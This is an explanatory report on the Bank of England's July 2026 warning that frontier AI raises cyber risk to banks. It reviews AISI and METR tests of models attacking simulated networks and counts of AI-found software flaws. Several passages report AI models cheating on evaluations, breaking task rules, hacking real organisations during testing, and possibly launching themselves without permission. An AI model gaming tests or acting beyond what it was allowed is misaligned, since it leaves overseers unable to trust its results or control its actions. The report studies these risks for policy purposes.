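# The Bank of England's July 2026 warning on AI and cyberattacks against banks

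## What the Bank of England said in July 2026

On 7 July 2026 the Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, warned that rapid progress in artificial intelligence had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and technical failures. The warning concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), whose job is to find and reduce threats to the financial system as a whole, issued it in the July *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

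The FPC said that frontier AI will make cyberattacks on financial firms more sophisticated and more damaging, although it will also help the firms defend themselves. It also said that because AI speeds up the discovery of weaknesses in software, firms will have to repair their systems faster and more often, which raises the chance that a faulty repair causes an outage. A bank's payment service could therefore fail because a criminal breaks in, or because the bank's own engineers, hurrying to prevent a break-in, install a change that stops payments. In the same report, the FPC warned separately about the high share prices and growing debts of AI companies.

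### The wording of the warning

The Bank made these claims more firmly in some places than in others. In the report's summary, the FPC wrote that frontier AI "will also increase the sophistication and impact of cyber-attacks", and that operational risks (the risks of failure in a firm's systems and processes) were "likely to increase". The Committee repeated both sentences at the top of the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), published the same day. In the record's more guarded account of their discussion, members judged that recent advances "could pose material risks to UK financial stability" and "could increase the speed, scale and sophistication" of malicious activity. In *Financial Stability Report Press Conference*, the Bank's Governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), told journalists that the latest models were "increasing the potential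 for cyber-attacks". The Committee put no figure on the increase in risk.

The body of the report supports the claim about repairs better than the claim about attacks. The FPC said that whether attackers gain more than defenders depends on how much further the models improve, how quickly malicious actors get hold of them, and how quickly firms change the way they find and fix flaws. The Committee was uncertain about all three and did not say which side would gain more. It noted that models had carried out simulated attacks in controlled tests, but said these results do not show that the models could reliably break into well-defended real systems.

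The Bank of England was less hesitant about repairs. The FPC wrote that the pace of repair work "will be substantially higher in any scenario going forward", and that errors will rise with it. Even if no criminals use AI, defenders may find so many flaws that fixing them strains firms and their suppliers. Bailey (2026) made this point explicitly two days after publication in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, telling the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the extra work could become a source of systemic risk even without malicious use.

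Press reports condensed this. Milliken and Seers wrote in a Reuters story of 7 July, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*, that the technology "increases banks' vulnerability to cyberattacks". Taaffe-Maguire (2026) listed "heightened cybersecurity vulnerabilities" among the threats in a Sky News story, *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*. The Reuters phrase is fair in the sense that banks become more vulnerable when attackers get better tools. It could also suggest that the Bank had examined banks' defences and found them inadequate, but the Bank published no such finding. The FPC described a stronger threat and a heavier workload, and published no assessment of how well banks were coping with either.

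The word "vulnerability" is part of the trouble, because the Bank's report uses it in two senses. The vulnerabilities that AI can identify and exploit are flaws in software, whoever uses it. Elsewhere in the report, the word refers to financial weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing by hedge funds. Milliken and Seers did report that the Bank thought it unclear whether better AI would strengthen attackers or defenders, but only near the end of their story. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, stayed closer to the Bank's report nine days later, saying that cyber risk is not new but that frontier AI could change its speed, scale and economics.

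The Bank probably knows more about banks' defences than it published. Bailey told Hillier that his assessment drew on the Bank's supervision of individual firms, and that he could not disclose what it had learned about each firm's preparedness. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) rejected a claim that the Bank's own cyber defences were unsophisticated, but declined to describe them in detail for security reasons. Outsiders can check much of the evidence about AI models, but they have to take the Bank's view of firms' readiness largely on trust.

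The warning is a judgement and created no new rule. The law requires the FPC to publish a stability report twice a year, and the Bank presents each one to Parliament. In the July report's discussion of frontier AI, the Committee endorsed practical steps that the authorities had set out in May and questioned whether firms' ability to recover from an attack was still good enough.

### The institutions

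Parliament set up the FPC after the global financial crisis, and the legislation took effect in April 2013. Its members include the Governor, the deputy governors and the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority. A Treasury official attends but cannot vote. Liz Oakes, a Committee member, said in a May 2026 speech that its early work was mostly about capital, the funds that let a bank absorb losses. The Committee has since focused more on technical disruption, because it wants households and businesses to keep access to payments, lending and insurance, which it calls vital services.

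Two regulators deal with individual firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate body, regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Both set rules on withstanding disruption. If one bank's payment service breaks down, the bank and these two regulators are the first to deal with it. The FPC becomes concerned when the failure could spread, or when one cause could stop payments at several banks at once.

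The government's main experts on hacking and AI work outside the FPC and the regulators. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, gives them threat intelligence and technical advice. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests AI models, and the FPC relied heavily on its results. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, leads the government's work on the financial sector's resilience. Firms and authorities meet in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank chairs jointly with UK Finance.

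### How a software flaw can stop a payment

Suppose a bank runs a service that customers use to pay wages, rent and suppliers. The service depends on code the bank's staff wrote, vendors' software, free open-source components and a cloud company's computers. A software flaw is a weakness in any of this software that an attacker could use, such as an error in one component that lets an outsider run commands on the payment system.

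Patching means changing software to remove a known flaw. According to the Bank of England, staff must first rule out a false alarm and judge how serious the flaw is. They then work out which systems and services contain it, assign it to the right team, fix it, test the fix and install it on live systems. Old technology and a large stock of components from outside suppliers slow this work. If attackers speed up, the delay from each manual step becomes more dangerous. But skipping steps is also risky, because a poorly tested fix may itself take the payment service down.

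This is why the FPC left open whether attackers or banks would gain more from AI. If the models prove better at finding and exploiting flaws than at helping with the long process of checking, testing and installing fixes, the advantage could shift to attackers. Attackers also need only one overlooked flaw, while a bank must deal with many, including flaws in its suppliers' products.

Attacker uplift is how much more an attacker can do, or how much faster or more cheaply, with AI than without it. Criminals attacked payment services long before frontier AI existed, so the use of AI in an attack does not demonstrate uplift unless it is known what the AI added. The FPC named three things it might add: more attacks, a shorter time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and "conceivably" a lower barrier to entry for less skilled people. AI also helps defenders, so even a large attacker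 uplift need not lead to more successful attacks.

UK regulators want banks to be operationally resilient, which means able to prevent disruption, keep essential services running through it, and recover. They do not expect banks to prevent every incident. Each firm must identify the services, such as payments, whose disruption could harm customers, the firm itself or financial stability. For each of these "important business services", the firm must be able to keep disruption within an "impact tolerance", the most disruption that can be tolerated, usually expressed as a length of time.

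Oakes explained that the FPC's tolerance for critical payments means firms must be able to make them on the intended date. A bank whose system goes down at noon and returns at three is within that tolerance if the day's critical payments still go out, but not if the system is still down at midnight and the payments have not been made. Where restoring a service would be impossible or would itself harm financial stability, the bank needs other measures that it has planned and tested.

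A bank has to meet this standard only in severe but plausible scenarios. In the July report, the FPC wrote that frontier AI "may move the bar" by making faster, larger and more correlated disruption credible. An attack that disables a bank's payment system and its main technology supplier in the same hour might once have seemed far-fetched. If AI makes such an attack plausible, the bank has to be ready for it, even though the text of the rule has not changed.

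A failure at one bank can also spread to others, and Oakes described three routes: shared technical systems, financial losses and shortages of cash, and loss of confidence. When the payment service stops, other firms do not receive money they were counting on. Some may then be unable to post collateral, the assets that secure their trades. Customers who hear of the trouble may withdraw money, including from sound banks.

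### From December 2025 to July 2026

The FPC's view of AI and cyberattacks hardened within seven months. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published on 2 December, the Committee already said that operational risks were growing because of geopolitical tension and advances in technology. It covered AI's usefulness to attackers in a general sentence, "New technologies may also increase the capabilities of cyberattackers", and gave more space to the future danger that quantum computers pose to encryption.

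At its next meeting, on 27 March 2026, the FPC looked mainly at financial firms' own use of AI. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), members saw little evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in ways that would threaten the financial system, but they expected the risks to grow, potentially fast. Cyber risk from AI was one of four channels they considered. The Committee published this judgement on 1 April, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

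Six days later the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, described it as a general-purpose model that Anthropic considered so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). The partners were to use the model to find flaws in their own products before attackers had anything similar.

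Within a week, on 14 April, Bailey said Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). The sector's first collective response was calmer. CMORG met on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This was a self-assessment by the firms and authorities whose readiness was in question. Eleven weeks later, the FPC was asking whether the current standard of recovery capability was still adequate.

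OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon showed a step up in cyber ability similar to that of Mythos, when AISI evaluated it in April. On 15 May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement telling firms how to prepare (the date is from Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). In the text on the FCA website, they describe the cyber capabilities of current models as "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". This is blunter than anything in the July report, where the FPC presented the test results alongside their limits. The authorities added that they did not intend the statement to introduce new expectations.

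The FPC met on 26 June, finalised the report's main sections that day, and published the report on 7 July. Bailey wrote to Hillier on 9 July in reply to questions she had sent a fortnight earlier. He listed reasons not to overstate the threat: the models were costly to run at scale, the most powerful versions were open only to trusted partners, and so far people seemed to have used them mainly for defence. But he went a little further than the Committee had on the standard that banks must meet, writing that an increase in the speed and complexity of attacks "raises the bar" for what counts as severe but plausible.

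## Controlled tests of how well AI models attack computer systems

The Bank of England's evidence that attackers could gain more powerful tools comes mostly from tests in which researchers give an AI model a computer system to break into and record how far it gets. AISI, the government's testing institute, ran the hacking tests. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent research organisation, ran broader tests, mainly of software engineering. Both found rapid improvement up to mid-2026, but had trouble measuring the newest models because their hardest tasks had become too easy.

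### What a time horizon measures

METR and AISI summarise a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes at a set success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the model spends on them, which may be only a few minutes.

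METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because a model succeeds that often only on easier tasks. METR's 50% figures are therefore not directly comparable with AISI's 80% figures.

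A horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times probably also overstate the models' abilities, because METR's professionals are new to each task and someone who already knew the system would be quicker.

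In March 2025 METR estimated that the 50% horizon for software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 it estimated a doubling time of about four months for the period since 2023. At the faster rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year rather than slightly more than threefold.

The Bank of England cited both estimates and added that the latest models could complete 16-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate. On 8 May 2026, the day it added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are not long enough. The Bank did not include this warning. The 16-hour figure is best read as a sign that the models had reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure.

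### AISI's cyber tasks and the 12-hour ceiling

AISI applied the same idea to hacking. The July report's chart of cyber capabilities comes from AISI's May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The tasks are self-contained puzzles that require a model to find and use a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It set the success rate at 80% and allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so this limit caps how much work the model can do on each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

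In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. It then tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did much better than either trend implied. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The chart cannot settle that question because the tasks are not long enough to find the models' limits. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Researchers can locate a model's horizon only if it fails some tasks, because the failures show where its success rate drops. With almost no failures, the true horizon could be a little above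 the longest task or far above it. The chart is therefore good evidence that the two models beat the earlier trend but poor evidence of how far they beat it, and nobody can read a new doubling time from it.

The token limit lowers the results. AISI keeps it so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit affects results more than it used to. In tests with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens, whereas older models had stopped improving early.

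The earlier trend is better supported than the size of the 2026 jump. When AISI left out any single model, its 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a separate study of hacking tasks with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The three estimates are not fully independent, because Lyptus used METR's method and the three groups tested many of the same companies' models. But the groups used different tasks, and all three estimates fall between four and six months.

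### The simulated company networks

Puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI built two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks with deliberate weaknesses, to test whether models can link the many steps needed to attack a company. One, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment.

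No model had finished either network until April 2026. That month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections of "Cooling Tower", so its failure to finish that network shows little about how it would handle industrial controls.

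AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. The Bank of England wrote that "recent frontier models" had completed both networks, but in the results AISI had published, only the newer version of Mythos Preview had done so.

Ten attempts are a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The apparent doubling between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck. But one success is enough to show that a model can carry out the whole attack without help, which is the more important finding. A 30% success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can retry freely, though in a guarded network each failed attempt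 gives someone another chance to notice.

AISI's July post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full run on its networks at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. These models did not finish the attack, and stronger ones may cost more. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that frontier models can be costly to use at scale, but the low cost of these runs makes that somewhat less reassuring.

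### Ten minutes against twelve hours

According to the July report, GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's advanced reverse-engineering challenges, which involve working out how a finished program operates without its original code. The model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds, roughly 70 times as fast as a human expert, who took around 12 hours.

A single task is weak evidence of how much faster the model is than a person on average. The Bank chose this one as an illustration, and finishing times can be compared only on tasks the model finishes. A fair average would also have to account for tasks on which the model works for an hour without making progress. The human time is uncertain too, since one expert may take far longer than another. METR, which has results for more than a hundred tasks, says AI agents are typically "several times faster" than people on the tasks they complete, a much lower figure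 than the Bank's example.

Even if the ratio of 70 to 1 is accurate for one step, it would not make a whole attack 70 times faster. If reverse engineering takes half the time in an attack and everything else still runs at human speed, cutting that half to almost nothing makes the attack about twice as fast. The gain approaches 70 only if the model speeds up nearly every step, so the network tests are more informative than timing a single step.

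### What the tests leave out

AISI's test networks were easier targets than a bank's. Nobody watched for intruders or responded to them, and the networks lacked defensive software that companies often run. A model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start, so the tests did not cover the first break-in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once inside them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

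The FPC repeated the main caveats in July. It supported them with METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which concluded that AI companies' most advanced internal agents could plausibly set themselves running without permission, but not robustly. The FPC acknowledged that METR had not directly tested the agents' ability to attack computer systems.

METR and AISI tested models working alone and compared the results with human times. This leaves another gap between the tests and the Bank's claim, because the tests did not directly measure how much a model helps an attacker. Researchers could measure that by giving similar people the same target, letting half of them use a model, and comparing the results. The existing results suggest that the help could be large, especially for someone who could not have done the work unaided. They do not show how much a skilled criminal group would gain,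 since such a group can already do much of what the models did.

Models can also score well by breaking the rules of a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had sometimes tried to cheat, and that its staff read through the records of each published evaluation to keep such attempts from inflating the results.

### Whether the leap was overstated

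Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, some people argued that the alarm about Mythos had gone too far. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), published in May, makes this objection in its headline. The story describes practical advantages, including faster scanning of large amounts of code and fewer false alarms, both of which Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, thought useful to defenders. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), published the same month, early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 said they had to direct the models and check their work.

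These accounts are evidence against the idea that an AI model can hack anything on command, but they are weaker evidence against the Bank's more careful claim. In support of that claim, an unnamed person in the Insurance Journal story said Mythos could find more than earlier models from a weaker prompt, which lowers the barrier to entry. The FPC had said only that a lower barrier was conceivable.

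The fullest test of the objection is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI distinguished finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of a flaw. An attacker needs both abilities, but participants in the public argument had treated them as one.

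Epoch AI found a jump in AI models' ability to exploit computer systems. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval one to five months). Some of the scores came from the AI companies themselves, but the index also included AISI's tests.

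Epoch AI also explained why others had seen no difference between the two models. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Others had used benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score, which hid the difference between them. AISI's 12-hour ceiling creates the same problem.

The case for a leap in finding flaws was weaker. No suitable benchmark was hard enough to measure it. Companies reported many more flaws after they gained access to Mythos Preview, but they were also spending much more on the search, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI gave the example of curl, widely used software that several AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it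 and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and identified serious flaws more accurately.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, went further than Epoch AI and denied that there had been a sudden jump. It cited an early 2025 forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year, and said the forecast had proved largely right. That is fair evidence about programming in general, but it does not rebut Epoch AI's finding, which is based on cyber benchmarks.

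The dispute matters little for the Bank's purposes. If Mythos Preview was seven months early, a model that kept to the old trend would have reached the same level around November 2026. Even someone who rejects the leap but accepts the trend should therefore have expected banks to face such models by the end of the year. The FPC's statement that models can exploit flaws at greater scale is well supported. Its statement that they can find flaws at greater scale is also true, though part of the change came from the money spent on searching.

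### Models released since July 2026

Completing AISI's first simulated network, "The Last Ones", soon stopped being rare for AI models. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average. Four other publicly released models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

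Kimi K3 was much weaker at developing exploits. On a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 flaws on average. The two institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results show the most the models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer should be able to get from them. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's parameters, which would affect how fast such abilities spread to criminals.

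METR's measure no longer produces clear results for some models. On 26 June, the day the FPC met, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the rules of its tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if the runs in which it broke the rules were counted as failures, 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, but judged from other evidence that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

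The most serious challenge to the Bank's caveats came in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under OpenAI's published definition, a model can earn this rating if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Campus Technology's description of what Astra can do with suitable tools and access matches the first criterion. OpenAI placed stronger restrictions on the model when it gave the rating.

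Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reported similar results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*: the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). This is a large gain within a few months, on challenges more realistic than purpose-built puzzles, though GPT-6 Astra still failed most of them.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures, notes that the model's score on one exploit benchmark fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws, probably because its training data included some of them. If so, other benchmarks based on known flaws, including several in Epoch AI's index, may overstate how well models deal with new ones. Still, a score of 39% on unfamiliar flaws is high enough to worry a bank.

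Anthropic has also released stronger models. It reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, across its internal cyber tests. These results are the company's own, and the tests do not directly measure how well the models attack defended networks.

Some models reached real organisations by accident. According to Mobile Europe, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had hacked an AI startup during testing, and Anthropic reported that Claude had hacked three organisations during an evaluation. In late July, agents in an AISI test also targeted real people and organisations, but without success, according to an institute report quoted by Willison (2026). These incidents show that models have succeeded outside simulations, but a break-in at a startup is still weak evidence about whether they could breach a bank with a full-time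 security team.

The Bank's caveat that test results do not show reliable attacks on well-defended targets is weaker than it was in July, because OpenAI now says a model has found and exploited new flaws in hardened systems. But an attacker on a bank must also get into a network that people are watching, stay unnoticed and do lasting damage, and none of these results shows a model doing that reliably. The Bank's caveat about active defenders still applies in full to AISI's network results, and AISI and CAISI repeated it in the Kimi K3 assessment. AISI said in April that it would build networks with live monitoring and incident response, but as of 26 October no post listed on its blog had announced a result from one.

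## Counts of software flaws found by AI, and the work of fixing them

Besides the controlled tests, the FPC relied on what organisations found when they used frontier models to search real software. The Bank of England reported that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had identified 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software and disclosed 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 projects. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, had published 26 flaws in one month, compared with fewer than five in a normal month. Mozilla had fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a month, about 20 times its usual number.

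The FPC cited these figures as evidence that AI may greatly increase the number of flaws that firms have to assess and repair. The figures show that the number is rising, but a bank's extra work is hard to estimate from them because the three organisations counted different things and all were reporting on their own products. Anthropic sells the model that found the flaws, and Palo Alto Networks announced its figures in a post that also recommends its security products.

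### From a candidate flaw to a fixed one

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. A candidate becomes a confirmed flaw when one of six outside security firms working with Anthropic reproduces the problem and judges it to be real. Confirmed flaws include some that other people had already reported and some that the maintainers will probably never fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach.

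Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" once it has reported it privately to a project's maintainers, even if the flaw is not public, as Coopersmith (2026) pointed out to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. A flaw counts as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

Some disclosed flaws are also unconfirmed, because Anthropic sends some candidates straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic had sent 1,129 flaws this way by 22 May, about 70% of the 1,596 that the Bank cited. Bailey was slightly more guarded than the FPC in his letter to the Treasury Committee, writing that Anthropic "claimed" to have identified the 23,019 candidates.

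Anthropic (2026) has since updated the counts on its public dashboard:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the November figures include flaws found by other Claude models and leave out many duplicates that Anthropic had previously counted. Even so, fixes clearly lag behind reports. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% in May to 12% in November, but the number still unpatched also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over that period, Anthropic's total grew by roughly 650 reports a month, while maintainers fixed about 100 a month.

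In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that the software industry usually allows before publishing a flaw, Anthropic was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had made without announcing them, and the maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days ended on 20 August for the last of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches counted in November were for this group, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched. Some of the unpatched reports will be false alarms or too minor to fix, but overload probably explains much of the shortfall. Several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

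VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's records about five months into the project and also concluded that people were still needed to validate and fix the flaws. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of them. The firms gave priority to flaws that looked serious, so the rate may be different for the roughly 31,600 they had not reviewed. The model was less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was. Among the candidates it rated high or critical that had been checked by May, reviewers agreed with the rating for about 62%, lowered it for about 28% and dismissed about 9% as false alarms.

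In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the data, because so few of the flaws had a patch and Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about details. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding by the time it reports the flaw, so that outsiders can later check that it has not altered the description. It has also published details of some older findings, including flaws in Linux and in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. Most of the findings remain unpublished, however, and outsiders cannot use the fingerprints to confirm that those flaws are real.

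### What Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks counted

Mozilla's figure is the most reliable of the three because it counts finished repairs. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the 423 bugs fixed in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, and outsiders reported 41. The other 111 were split about evenly between bugs found by Mythos Preview, by other AI models, and by Mozilla's older methods. Mozilla therefore used AI models to find about 345 of the 423, or four in five.

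The "20 times" figure compares April with the 2025 average of 21.5 fixes a month, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla fixed between 60 and 70 bugs in each of February and March, so April's total was six or seven times that of either month.

Some of these bugs would not have been useful to an attacker. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. But Mozilla generally does not build exploits to test whether bugs would work in an attack. Firefox has several layers of defence, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through them.

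Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) reported 26 entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws. The entries covered 75 separate issues, and the company said AI models had found most of them. A usual month has fewer than five entries, so 26 is more than five times the usual number. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) used the 75 issues instead of the entries and reported a figure of more than seven times.

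The security blog flyingpenguin, which regards the publicity around Mythos as marketing, checked the figure against Palo Alto Networks' list of advisories. It found 23 entries, not 26, and three of those were for products from CyberArk, a subsidiary whose flaws Palo Alto said it had excluded. That leaves 20, still at least four times the usual number. The blog also noted that several flaws were useful only to someone who already had an administrator's login or access to the device. A more serious flaw, which attackers were already exploiting, was not among the AI findings.

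May's count may also be a poor guide to later months. Palo Alto Networks had just scanned more than 130 products with the new models for the first time, so the total included flaws that had built up over years. It matters a great deal to banks whether such totals continue, and the FPC advised firms to plan for a lasting increase.

The evidence since then favours the FPC. Mozilla fixed 167 flaws in Firefox 159, released on 27 October, and rated 108 of them high severity, according to the Japanese news report *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (Security NEXT, 2026). Mozilla's CVE entries have increased partly because it changed how it records bugs. In April it grouped 316 bugs under three entries, but it now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. They warn that CVE counts alone are a poor measure of security.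 Still, 167 flaws in one release is several times what Mozilla fixed in a typical month of 2025.

Newer models also keep finding flaws that earlier searches missed. In November OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) reported that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle were fixing near-record numbers of flaws or releasing fixes more often. In October Oracle fixed 1,295 flaws in one quarterly release, according to a headline on Security NEXT.

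### What a bank does with each flaw

None of these totals measures a bank's workload. A bank uses only some of the 680 projects on Anthropic's list, and it can install hundreds of Firefox fixes in one update. But the companies stop counting when they release a fix, and much of a bank's work comes after that.

The bank's staff first have to rule out false alarms. A supplier has normally done this for its own products, but someone has to reproduce any problem found in the bank's own code. Mozilla had its AI system write a test that triggers each suspected bug, and according to Techzine it treats a crash in a special diagnostic version of Firefox as strong evidence that the bug is real. A bank could do the same with modern code that it can run in isolation. An old payment system that works only when connected to a dozen others is much harder to test this way.

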